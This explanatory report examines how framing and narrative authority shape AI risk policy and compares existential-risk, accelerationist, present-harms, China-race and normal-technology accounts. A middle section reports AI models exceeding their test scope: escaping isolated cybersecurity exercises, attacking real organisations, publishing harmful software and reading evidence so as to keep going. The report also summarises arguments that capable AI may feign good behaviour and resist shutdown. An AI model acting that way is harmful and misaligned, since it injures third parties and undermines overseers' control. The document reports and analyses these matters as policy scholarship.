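# Who defines AI risk in public debate, and how that shapes which solutions seem legitimate

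## What is narrative authority, and how can a story make a policy look legitimate?

In public debate about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), some participants worry most about biased decisions, surveillance or lost jobs. Others worry about criminals and hostile states using AI, or about AI systems that people can no longer control. They also disagree about who causes these harms and who should prevent them. Scientists, company executives, journalists, officials and campaigners all offer answers, and an answer to one of these questions tends to come with answers to the others.

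Narrative authority is the recognised standing to say what a problem is, who is responsible for it and what to do about it, so that even people who disagree start from that account. The term has no fixed technical meaning. Literary scholars use it for a narrator's credibility in a novel, campaigners speak more loosely of "narrative power", and no discipline has an agreed measure of it. It differs from both attention and formal power. A person can be in the news every day without being taken seriously, and a regulator can fine a company even when everybody believes the company's version of events.

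### Where the idea comes from

Much of the thinking about how describing a problem leads towards a remedy goes back to the idea of a frame. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) defined framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A frame can define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. Entman's example was American foreign news during the cold war. Journalists picked out a civil war abroad as a problem, traced it to communist rebels, condemned the rebels' atheistic aggression and commended American support for the other side. Not every text does all four, but a reader who has accepted the problem, its cause and the moral judgement is already close to accepting the remedy.

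Omissions also affect which policies look legitimate. A policy can look extreme largely because nobody with standing has proposed it. Before the Gulf War of 1991, American political elites tacitly agreed not to argue for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, and news coverage was limited to two options, war now or sanctions now with war probably later. Proposing anything else breached what Entman called "the bounds of acceptable discourse". Journalists did not find such views newsworthy, so few people heard them, and elites therefore felt no pressure to consider other options.

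The political scientist Deborah Stone's article *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (Political Science Quarterly, 1989) sorts accounts of harm by whether anyone acted on purpose and whether anyone meant the result. The textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* gives natural disasters as an example of an accidental cause, and companies that choose profit over pollution control as an example of an intentional one. An inadvertent cause is a deliberate act that does harm nobody wanted, including through ignorance or carelessness. A mechanical cause is something without a will of its own that causes harm after people have designed, programmed or trained it. Stone argued that people fight over these labels because each carries a different duty. Nobody owes anything for an accident, but a careless firm has to change its ways or pay. Whoever tells the story usually also has someone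 in mind to fix the problem.

AI is hard to place in this scheme because it looks like a mechanical cause, but people disagree about whether it is only a mechanism. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) combined computer analysis of millions of news articles and social media posts with 57 interviews of AI professionals. One of the three main debates it identified was about AI's "mind", with views ranging from a passive tool to a humanlike digital mind. The professionals' main difficulties included assigning responsibility for AI's effects on society. How people describe AI's mind bears on who they hold responsible. A speaker who describes a model as wanting something begins to shift the cause away from the people who built it, although that does not fully excuse them.

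*The Culture of Public Problems* (1981), by the sociologist Joseph Gusfield, examines how one group's account of a problem prevails over others, using the case of drinking and driving in the United States. Officials and safety organisations defined road deaths largely as a problem of the drunk driver, with policing and moral persuasion as the remedy. They could have defined them instead as a problem of car design, road building, or bars that people could reach only by car. Gusfield said that a group "owns" a public problem when it can create and influence the public definition of it. Owning a problem is separate from having caused it or having a duty to solve it, and some groups, such as car makers in this case, would much rather not own it.

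Ulrich Beck, a German sociologist of risk, used the term "relations of definition", by analogy with Marx's relations of production. These are the rules and institutions that determine who must prove that something is dangerous, to whom, and with what evidence, and who pays if it is. If the people at risk must prove the danger but the maker holds the data, the maker has an advantage no matter how well the other side writes.

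Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, uses the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a shared and institutionally supported picture of the future that a technology should bring or prevent. In 2009 she and Sang-Hyun Kim compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. American institutions had grown up around a picture of nuclear power as a dangerous force that the state must contain, while South Korean institutions had grown up around a picture of it as a means to national development. Different policies therefore seemed natural in the two countries, even though the technology was much the same. A newspaper can change its frame within a week, but these imaginaries change more slowly because they are built into ministries and their budgets.

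Narrative authority is closest to Gusfield's concept of ownership, but it also includes the contents of the story, which Entman and Stone describe. Beck's work suggests why this authority is so unevenly spread even before debate begins.

### What makes a rule legitimate

In *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), the sociologist Mark Suchman defined legitimacy as a general perception that an organisation's actions are desirable, proper or appropriate within some system of norms and beliefs. Because legitimacy is a perception, people can grant it to a bad rule or deny it to a good or lawful one. Suchman distinguished approval out of self-interest and approval on moral grounds from a third state, in which people take an arrangement so much for granted that they hardly consider an alternative. The missing option of negotiation in 1990 is an example of this third state.

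Political scientists, following Fritz Scharpf, also distinguish between two reasons people may accept a rule. One is who made it and how, such as an elected parliament after open hearings. The other is that it works. A story about a danger affects both. *One Health in the public mind*, a study of how people explain diseases that pass from animals to humans, starts from the premise that problem definitions shape which solutions count as legitimate or feasible. It sets out a standard template in which a villain causes the problem, a victim suffers from it and a hero must act. The hero's role is valuable because it lends credibility to the solutions its holder proposes. If company engineers are the heroes, voluntary industry standards look like the sensible work of people who understand the technology, but if the company is the villain, the same standards look like a conflict of interest.

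Officials can check whether a rule against biased hiring software has reduced bias, but they cannot check in the same way whether a rule has prevented a catastrophe that has never happened. The more a debate focuses on unprecedented danger, the more people's acceptance of a rule has to depend on the rule-maker's standing and how the rule was made, rather than on its results.

### From standing to decision

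The idea that whoever controls the story determines the solution is really a chain of five claims:

1. Standing to speak: journalists, officials or the public treat certain people as competent to describe the danger.
2. Coverage: the account these people give reaches an audience with its causes and remedies more or less intact.
3. Public belief: people who meet the account come to hold it, or at least to reason from it.
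4. Range of acceptable policies: politicians find that some measures now sound reasonable and others extreme.
5. Decision: a government adopts something within that range, and would have adopted something else under a different account.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. A lobbyist with access to a minister can turn standing into a policy decision without involving the public. Influence also runs in the other direction, as when a government appoints a company's chief executive to an advisory board and journalists then treat that person as an authority.

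The history of measles in the United States shows how hard it is to prove that a story produced a policy. *Measles, Media and Memory* traced the causes that two newspapers gave for the disease after a vaccine existed. The newspapers first treated measles as an accident of nature. They then blamed people who did not understand vaccination and politicians who cut programmes without foreseeing the effect, and finally individuals who deliberately spread or believed misinformation. Stone considers this last kind of explanation typically conservative. Yet the federal government took a larger role in oversight and provision, and local authorities gained wider powers to require vaccination. The story and the policy may never have been opposed, because blaming people who wilfully refuse vaccination is also a good argument for making it compulsory. One causal story can support several remedies, so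 anyone who wants to show that it produced a particular policy has to explain why it led to that remedy rather than the others.

### What the research methods can show

Researchers use three main methods on this chain, and each is good for a different stretch of it.

Discourse analysis closely examines how texts assign roles, blame and authority through their wording and omissions. *A Framing Analysis of Consultation Submissions on the WHO Global Strategy* applied a version of it to what companies, governments and charities told the World Health Organization about harmful drinking. Private-sector bodies most often used an "individual choice" account, in which a minority fails to drink responsibly, though a few government bodies used it too. None of the submissions defined responsible drinking. A keyword count would miss this omission, which is useful to anyone who sells alcohol. Discourse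 analysis shows how a speaker claims standing and which remedies the speaker excludes without saying so. It cannot show that any official was persuaded, and careful analysts may read the same passage differently.

Content analysis counts topics, sources or frames in a defined body of texts, so it suits the study of media coverage. It can show that one explanation appears three times as often as another, or that a newspaper rarely quotes a certain kind of expert. Entman warned that coders often add up positive and negative statements as though all were equally prominent, and so misdescribe what most readers take in. A count also can't show why a frame is there, such as whether a journalist chose it or a press office supplied it. Anthis and colleagues added interviews partly for this reason. Their text models mapped the topics, and the interviews showed how people in the field used them.

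Only framing experiments test cause and effect directly. Researchers show randomly chosen groups different versions of a message and compare their answers. In the best-known example, which Entman retells, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a disease that would kill 600 people. When told that a programme would certainly "save" 200 of them, 72 percent of participants preferred it to a gamble, but only 22 percent did when told that 400 "will die" under the same programme. Narratives about real institutions have smaller effects. *Participatory Research to Build Narrative Power* (2026) divided about 1,580 people into four groups and asked whom they blamed for the cost and complexity of American health care. Those who read an account stressing unaffordable care gave patients an average blame score of 2.05, against 2.33 in the control group, a small but real difference of about a quarter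 of a standard deviation. The dominant narrative barely changed the score, possibly because people already knew it well.

The source of a message can matter as much as its wording. In one of the most direct tests of a source's standing, *On the Limits of Framing Effects* (2001), the political scientist James Druckman found that a frame shifted readers' opinions when they thought it came from the *New York Times*, but not when they thought it came from the *National Enquirer*, a supermarket tabloid.

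Experiments are also limited because participants read one short text with full attention and usually answer within minutes. Outside the laboratory, they meet rival accounts and forget most of them. It is also unclear what participants' answers mean. Druckman (2001) noted in a companion article that some scholars take framing effects as evidence that citizens are not competent. Entman argued that if support for a policy is 40, 50 or 60 percent depending on the wording, nobody can say which figure is the public's real view without first agreeing which wording was fair.

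None of the three methods shows whether a story changed the government's decision. To establish that, researchers need drafts, minutes, dates and testimony, and some way of judging what the government would have done without the story.

### One set of events, four readings

In July 2026, two leading AI companies disclosed that their models had entered real outside systems during tests. On 21 July, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and, on 30 July, published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

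Anthropic's September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, gives the fullest account of the Anthropic cases and adds a fourth incident that the company's first search had missed. Each time, a version of its Claude model was doing a security exercise that required it to break into a fictional target. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and the models attacked real organisations. One published harmful software that outside systems then installed. Another attacked a real company because the company shared a name with the fictional target. A third realised that its surroundings were real and stopped. Anthropic found no coordination between models, no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the assigned task.

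Anthropic also changed its own causal story. In July it called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September it called them misalignment, meaning that the models' own behaviour was at fault. It said they had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model wrote. In Stone's terms, the company had moved the cause from the people who set up the test towards the models it had trained.

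Other people read the same events in other ways, and their remedies followed.

Many experts saw a loss of control. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI described the OpenAI case as a warning shot and said "we got lucky this time", as quoted in The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Within days, two members of the US Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, had introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers to keep the technical means to slow or shut down any model that cost $100 million or more to train. Anthropic drew a broader lesson from its own cases and argued for coordinated, verifiable pacing of the most advanced AI development.

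Another account blames careless testing. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security firm Sophos, McKerchar called the OpenAI case "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and saw the same problem in Anthropic's disclosure. TechSpot reported that Anthropic itself spoke of a "failure of operational security". If careless testing is the problem, the remedy is ordinary and fairly cheap: isolating the test environments and setting rules for outside contractors. Anthropic says it has done both.

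A third, hypothetical reading treats the incidents as a national security matter. People who held this view would stress that a machine able to break into companies by mistake could break into power stations on purpose. The natural remedy, also hypothetical, would be to move such tests into government facilities, vet the staff and restrict what companies publish. Anthropic's disclosure would look like a leak rather than the candour it appears to be in the other readings.

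Finally, some industry analysts suspected that the announcement was a bid for publicity. In *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, Constellation Research asked whether it was a real worry or marketing, and quoted the analyst Chirag Mehta's mock paraphrase of the company: "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3." The remedy that best fits this suspicion would be independent investigators with full access and less reliance on company statements. This is an inference, though Constellation did raise the idea of a standards body modelled on FINRA, the self-regulator of American stockbrokers.

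The evidence supports some of these readings better than others. Anthropic's researchers reran parts of the most serious incident with clearer signs that the target was real, and the model still took offensive actions, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which British government testers deliberately gave the same model internet access, and it again took unauthorised actions. A bad network setting therefore cannot be the whole explanation. But Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents, so careless testing remains a necessary part of the explanation. The suspicion that the company wanted publicity concerns its motive and is compatible with either explanation. That suspicion has been somewhat harder to sustain since September, when the company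 replaced its first account with a less flattering one.

Beck's questions apply to the whole episode. Anthropic held the records, chose the search method, used its own model for much of the searching and wrote the first public description. It has since given METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, wide access for an investigation of at least eight weeks. Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained in The Next Web about the OpenAI case: "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

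### The European response

The European Union already had a law that could apply to such events. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and guidance from the European Commission, the EU's executive, lists loss of control and offensive cyber operations among those risks. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July. Two days later, its AI Office gained the power to enforce these requirements. Citing a Euronews report, Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the office later judged the companies' voluntary documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

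On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's yearly sales. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a spokesperson would say only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

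Whether the Act applies depends on how one describes what happened. It exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market or in service, but not testing in real-world conditions. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act very clearly does not cover development and testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when it escapes from a test. An unnamed Commission official answered that the Commission would not police testing as such, but that the Act applies once a model gets out and affects the EU market. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Commission likens this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison makes the Commission's position look reasonable, because few people would think a laboratory's freedom to do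 research extends to the town outside.

In September, the Commission also told MLex (2026) that even internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. People familiar with the matter later told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Together with the previous argument, this makes three legal routes to the same companies, which suggests the Commission is more certain that there is a problem than that it has the power to act on it.

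American institutions have defined the events to fit the legal tools they already had. Bot Mutiny lists a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into possible harm to consumers and a non-profit's lawsuit against OpenAI under California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the lawsuit completely without merit. In both cases, the available legal tool shaped the definition of the problem, although the definition is supposed to come first.

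A persuasive account also cannot settle the European question by itself. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told MLex that the exemption cannot create a "regulatory black hole" around an agent at large. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to say how it interprets the exemption. He said legislators will have to update the law if the broad reading is right. Under that reading, the Commission could convince people of its account of what went wrong and still have no power to punish it.

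## Which accounts of AI risk compete, and what does each recommend?

Most arguments about AI risk in English-language debate draw on one or more of five general accounts that people developed long before the incidents of July 2026. Their supporters disagree about remedies as much as about dangers. Some want a worldwide ban on the most advanced research, while others believe any delay kills people.

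| Account | What is wrong | Who is responsible | Remedy | Who should apply it | What looks illegitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | Companies are building AI that nobody will be able to control | AI companies, and governments that let them continue | An international halt, with the means to enforce it | Governments acting together on expert advice | Voluntary safeguards, national races, waiting for proof |
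| Accelerationism | Fear and regulation hold back a technology that could save lives | Regulators and campaigners for caution | Freedom to build | Markets | Pauses, licences, precaution |
| Present harms | Organisations use AI to exploit, watch and discriminate | The companies and agencies that build, buy and run it | Enforceable rules, redress, refusal of harmful systems | Affected communities and democratic bodies | Self-regulation, policy built on speculation |
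| Race with China | A rival power may gain a lasting lead | China, and domestic rules that slow American firms | Faster development at home, limits on chip exports | The national government, with leading companies | One-sided restraint, treaties that nobody can verify |
| Normal technology | People misuse AI and deploy it badly, as with earlier technologies | The people and organisations that use it | Resilience: stronger defences throughout society | Many existing institutions, not one controller | Bans on open models, emergency powers |

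### Existential risk

*The Problem* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is one of the starkest statements of this view. MIRI is a Californian non-profit that has spent two decades studying how to control advanced AI. *The Problem* starts from the claim that AI progress will not stop at human ability. For example, programs that play the board game Go went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest.

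A system that can finish long and difficult tasks must also keep working towards a goal despite obstacles. The chess program Stockfish does this without feelings about its opponent. For a far more capable system, people who tried to switch it off or change its goal would be another obstacle. Developers cannot yet choose that goal reliably. They adjust a model during training until its outputs score well, but nobody can inspect the resulting model to determine what it will pursue. MIRI compares training with evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced people who like junk food. Good behaviour in tests proves little, since a system that would take power if it could has strong reason to behave well until it can.

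The last step concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people in all abilities. It could kill everyone without malice, by putting the land, energy and materials that people live on to some other use. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at over 90 percent unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, has said that he would give governments a figure of 10 percent within 20 years, and on another occasion that he really thinks the risk is above 50 percent. The argument holds even at the lower estimate, because engineers usually make a technology safe by letting it fail and then repairing it, and nobody would be left to do that after extinction.

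MIRI blames the AI companies and suspects that their safety work is often "a fig leaf to ward off regulation". It wants governments to create an "off switch" by identifying the developers, tracking the hardware, confining advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites and settling who may order a shutdown. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty along these lines that would let people keep the safe AI they already use. On this view, a national lead in AI is worthless because whoever builds a superintelligence will not control it.

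Many people who believe AI poses an existential risk still oppose a ban. Some of them run AI companies and think that careful developers should stay ahead of careless ones. Belief in existential risk is therefore a poor guide to whether someone wants a ban, licensing or a well-funded safety team.

### Accelerationism

In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI, published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes him saying that AI could save lives "if we let it" and comparing present-day medicine to the stone age. If that is right, whoever delays AI shares the blame for the deaths it would have prevented. Andreessen called such deaths "a form of murder", according to 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*. In Stone's terms, he described the inadvertent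 harm of a cautious rule as intentional.

The argument is stronger without the claim of murder. Patients who die waiting for a treatment are hard to identify, whereas people harmed by a released product can be identified and can sue, so officials who want to avoid blame will tend to wait too long. Andreessen also opposes regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its own regulation for its own benefit. A licence that a giant company can easily afford may keep a start-up out. He trusts markets instead because, in Fortune's (2023) summary, central systems have no need to look out for the individual. Fortune added that he had hardly mentioned several centuries of market crashes.

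The accelerationist argument that delaying AI lets people die in the meantime is strongest when the harms AI might cause are of ordinary size. Extinction would kill everyone, so an accelerationist also has to believe either that the chance of it is tiny or that going slower would not reduce it.

### Present harms

People who stress present harms start from damage that somebody can already document. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) lists exploitative data work in poorer countries, the growing power of a few companies, personalised surveillance, fraud, the commercial use of other people's cultural works, military uses and rising energy consumption. It also includes the careless use of AI in welfare, credit, hiring and the courts.

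One of Rehak's examples shows why better engineering alone cannot be the remedy. A lender's system that scores people by income can either be statistically accurate and reproduce the pay gap between men and women, or be fair and statistically wrong. No engineer can say which is right, so the people affected need a say in the decision. Rehak holds organisations responsible throughout. Saying that an AI system "decided" something diverts attention from the company that programmed it or the authority that bought it.

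The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded in 2021, applies the same thinking to research. Its research philosophy calls for technology "based on community needs, not on market demands" (quoted in Oldenburg and Papyshev's *The Stories We Govern By*, 2025). DAIR says community members should help choose the problem, take part through to publication and be paid for their work. They should also be free to conclude that nobody should build the system.

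This account's great strength is its evidence, because victims can testify and officials can check whether a rule has helped them. But good evidence of today's harms is no reason to doubt that AI could cause a different harm in the future.

### The race with China

Some American politicians and strategists think the main danger is that the United States will fall behind in AI. In an executive order of January 2025, President Trump declared that the country must "act decisively to retain global leadership in artificial intelligence". People who hold this view expect AI to determine which countries have military and economic power. They argue that if American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, the same technology will still be built, but its Chinese owners will set the rules for its use.

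Accelerationists and supporters of the AI race both dislike domestic regulation, but they disagree about the role of the state. Andreessen wants the government not to interfere, whereas a government that wants to win a race needs to restrict chip exports, guard secrets and perhaps direct companies. The race account is also distinctly American. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe Chinese policy as presenting AI as a tool for social stability and economic modernisation under central planning.

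This account depends on the winner being able to control the AI it has built, which MIRI denies. The account also leaves room for caution, since a country that has to stop after causing a disaster would lose its lead too. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, treats resilience and risk management as core parts of a competitive national strategy.

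### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject both the hopes and the fears about superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies while people stayed in charge.

"AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of AI methods from the development of products and from the slow process of organisations learning to use them. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around it. Adoption is rightly slower still where mistakes can cause serious harm. A tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in its developer's own checks but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. A sudden improvement in what models can do therefore need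 not cause equally sudden changes outside the laboratory.

Narayanan and Kapoor put the main defences against misuse outside the model. A model cannot distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, but email filters, browsers and trained staff can stop many frauds. They call a catastrophic loss of control "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. Early in 2025, for example, astronomers put an asteroid's chance of hitting the Earth at about 2 percent, and further measurements then settled the matter. The risk of nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because no measurement can settle it.

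Their remedy is resilience, the ability to keep functioning after a shock. They oppose nonproliferation, their term for policies that keep powerful AI in few hands, because a society that relies on a handful of models has a single point of failure. They also offer an explicit theory of legitimacy, arguing that a liberal state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They say that many scholars who opposed California's 2024 AI safety bill did so because its justification failed this test. The principle is attractive, but people who reasonably fear a catastrophe can also appeal to it, objecting that an unregulated company exposes them to that risk without their consent.

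Narayanan and Kapoor see little reason for countries to neglect safety in order to compete on AI, because accidents mostly hurt the country where they happen. Nuclear power, for example, did not lead to an arms race as nuclear weapons did. However, their argument excludes military AI and foreign cyberattacks, the areas where people who believe in a race have the most evidence.

Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. He accepted their view of the economy but thought that AI's unforeseeable dangers justified extraordinary regulation. They call an intervention more extraordinary if it restricts activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens someone other than the wrongdoer, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features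 it has, the stronger its justification must be. They concede that schools, hospitals and power grids face real danger from AI-assisted attacks, but argue that restrictions would delay that danger by only months, because freely available models are months behind the best ones. Resilience, however, requires patient work by many public bodies, and they themselves describe the American government as bad at such work, which is awkward for their case.

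*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, attributes the original essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true. That would not make the essay wrong. The incidents of July 2026 are a better argument against it. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected badly behaved systems to fail early tests, before anyone trusted them with much. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did misbehave in tests, but real organisations suffered the consequences. Defenders of the normal-technology view can answer that proper isolation would probably have prevented the Anthropic cases, and that poor isolation is an ordinary engineering fault.

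### Three manifestos compared

Oldenburg and Papyshev asked how accounts of AI risk limit the choices that governments consider. They used discourse analysis on one text from each of three groups: MIRI's essay, Andreessen's manifesto and DAIR's research philosophy. They treated each text as a sociotechnical imaginary and compared the three on four dimensions.

The accounts differ first in the future each writer wants. MIRI thinks survival must come before anything else. Andreessen expects endless growth and believes more technology can solve every material problem. DAIR wants technology that is accountable to marginalised communities.

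MIRI says that AI companies and researchers do not take the danger seriously, and that all of humanity could lose, including any government that briefly gains power from AI. Andreessen treats entrepreneurs as heroes and sceptics as obstacles to progress. DAIR wants to share out research funding and authority over research.

The accounts also differ on a third dimension, the role of science and technology. MIRI fears that AI systems will take over invention and carry it beyond human understanding. Andreessen sees invention as the source of both moral and material progress. DAIR denies that any technology is politically neutral and regards refusing to build a technology as a principled choice.

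The last dimension, how much power people still have over events, matters most for the conclusion. MIRI sees a narrow chance for governments to act together. Andreessen rejects determinism in theory but accepts only free markets as a route to prosperity. DAIR expects AI to deepen existing inequalities unless communities resist.

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three are deterministic. Each group presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy, which narrows the choice of policies. They see similar thinking in law. The EU's AI Act sorts many uses of AI into risk classes in advance, and President Biden's 2023 order used the amount of computing power as a trigger for regulation. Oldenburg and Papyshev recommend "pragmatic governance", in which officials would record what AI actually does, test rules on a small scale, give people who are harmed a way to complain and obtain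 redress, and keep revising the rules.

One text per group is weak evidence for a claim about whole movements, and Oldenburg and Papyshev call their own analysis a snapshot. The texts also differ in kind. MIRI argues for a policy, Andreessen wrote a polemic, and DAIR's document explains how to do research. If DAIR's document says more about communities than about regulators, its purpose may be the reason. A more moderate writer on existential risk, or a lawyer who brings discrimination cases, would have accepted more remedies.

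Oldenburg and Papyshev also describe critical scholars inconsistently. In neighbouring sentences, they say these scholars suggest that governance is futile, then call them "pro-regulation" and credit them with influencing the AI Act. They later attribute the futility view only to "some" critical scholars, which is more plausible but means the category contains two groups with opposite advice. The passages they quote from DAIR contain demands, which people who thought reform hopeless would be unlikely to make.

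"Determinism" is also a doubtful label, because a conditional warning leaves people able to change the outcome. A doctor gives such a warning when telling a patient to stop smoking or die early. Oldenburg and Papyshev's own advice takes much the same form: they expect poor governance unless policymakers change their approach. Their evidence better supports the narrower finding that MIRI and Andreessen each consider only one kind of remedy adequate.

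It is a separate question whether this narrows what governments do. Oldenburg and Papyshev say it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers, and they leave that question to future interviews. One of their own examples is evidence against such narrowing. Britain's AI Security Institute works on catastrophic risks as well as on misuse and bias, and they praise it for that breadth.

The hardest objection to pragmatic governance, from MIRI's side, is that officials who learn from observed failures will learn too late if there is no recovering from the first serious one. Oldenburg and Papyshev reply that most AI failures today are small and visible, and that nuclear regulators improved their rules after accidents. But they acknowledge that nobody has settled whether the nuclear comparison holds, and pragmatic governance is a safe alternative to MIRI's plan only if it does.

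### Why the lists differ

Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues divide the debate into four narratives in an article for *Nature Human Behaviour*, which Hertie School's *Anita Gohdes* (2024) summarises. Three are existential risk, accelerationism and immediate harm to society. Proponents of the fourth, "balanced risks", want a single system of governance for both existential and immediate dangers. Gilardi and colleagues warn that dominant narratives can distort research and policy and leave less publicised concerns neglected, and they call for studies of who promotes which narrative and why.

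"Balanced risks" is unusual on the list because it has no culprit of its own. It describes people who accept two of the other diagnoses at once. The category is a useful reminder that many people do not belong to a camp, but a balanced view gives little guidance when a remedy for one danger makes the other worse.

In a later paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Emma Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used only two narratives, which were enough to study whether one concern crowds out the other. Rehak discusses about a dozen narratives because they are claims about the technology, such as that AI is autonomous, neutral or able to save the climate. People in opposing camps can share such a claim. For example, MIRI and Andreessen both expect AI to change everything, which Rehak doubts.

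Some of Rehak's technical claims have aged badly. Rehak wrote that all existing systems were specialised, and that "general purpose" was a misleading marketing term for tools suited to entertainment, artistic inspiration, programming help and spam. Models that can break into a company's systems over many steps do not fit that description. Rehak's political argument has lasted better. Anthropic found that its models had pursued no goal beyond the assigned task, which is consistent with Rehak's point that organisations set the systems' purposes. The companies would be no less responsible for a capable system than for a weak one.

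Differences in publication dates and definitions explain much of the remaining disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay in April 2025, six months after Gilardi and colleagues' article. The race with China is missing from the four narratives, and Oldenburg and Papyshev treat it largely as a form of accelerationism. That is reasonable in a study of attitudes to regulation, but it obscures who gains authority, because government officials gain from a national race and entrepreneurs from free markets.

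### Where the accounts combine

Groups that disagree about AI risk can support the same measures for different reasons. Kapoor and Narayanan say that both they and believers in "abnormal" AI support transparency, outside audits and legal protection for safety researchers. Critics of AI's present harms also have reason to want outsiders to test AI, because a company has little incentive to count its own biased decisions. These groups would still disagree about what to do when a system fails a test. MIRI would want development to stop, DAIR might want the affected community to be able to refuse the system, and Narayanan and Kapoor would want defenders to get the information quickly.

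Both sides could also support liability, the duty to pay for damage. It compensates people AI has already injured and gives companies a reason to avoid larger accidents. But nobody can collect damages after human extinction, so people who fear extinction would need liability to deter companies through claims over smaller failures or through compulsory insurance.

Some advocates deliberately look for such overlaps. MIRI hopes that its off switch will find wider support than a ban because governments could also use it in lesser emergencies, such as a flood of automated misinformation during an epidemic. *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers* (2026), a briefing by the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, warns of AI that may be uncontrollable. It also traces the risk to the interaction of capabilities, institutions and infrastructure, which is similar to how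 critics of present harms describe it.

A review on the legal site Jotwell notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's normal-technology case against drastic controls does not extend to laws on deepfakes, lost jobs or environmental damage. Someone can therefore see AI as a normal technology and still want a good deal of regulation.

Uncertainty can also lead people with different accounts of AI risk to support similar measures. Fist and Khan, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026), doubt that anyone knows how much automated AI research will speed up progress or how dangerous that would be, but they still think some preparation is worthwhile. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise favour "no regret" measures, such as early warning systems and whistleblower protections, which would help whichever account is right.

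They do not think that every dispute has such a solution. Open models, which anyone can download and run, are the clearest case. Narayanan and Kapoor favour them because they spread power and give more people the means of defence, but admit that open models might make a superintelligence harder to control. MIRI considers that risk sufficient reason to oppose releasing a sufficiently advanced model. Compromise is hard because a developer cannot take back a published model.

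## Who counts as an expert on AI risk?

No profession has an accepted claim to expertise on AI risk. Structural engineers are licensed and can learn from which bridges stood and which fell. People who predict whether an AI system will permanently escape human control have no such licence and no past cases to learn from. Qualified people therefore disagree widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives two extremes. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 percent, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, thinks it is effectively zero.

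### What gives people standing

Prizes are the most visible source of standing. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, and Hinton also shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Ministers and journalists listen to people who hold such prizes. But the judges were rewarding discoveries about how machines learn, and the three winners disagree about the danger, since Hinton and Bengio warn of catastrophe and LeCun does not.

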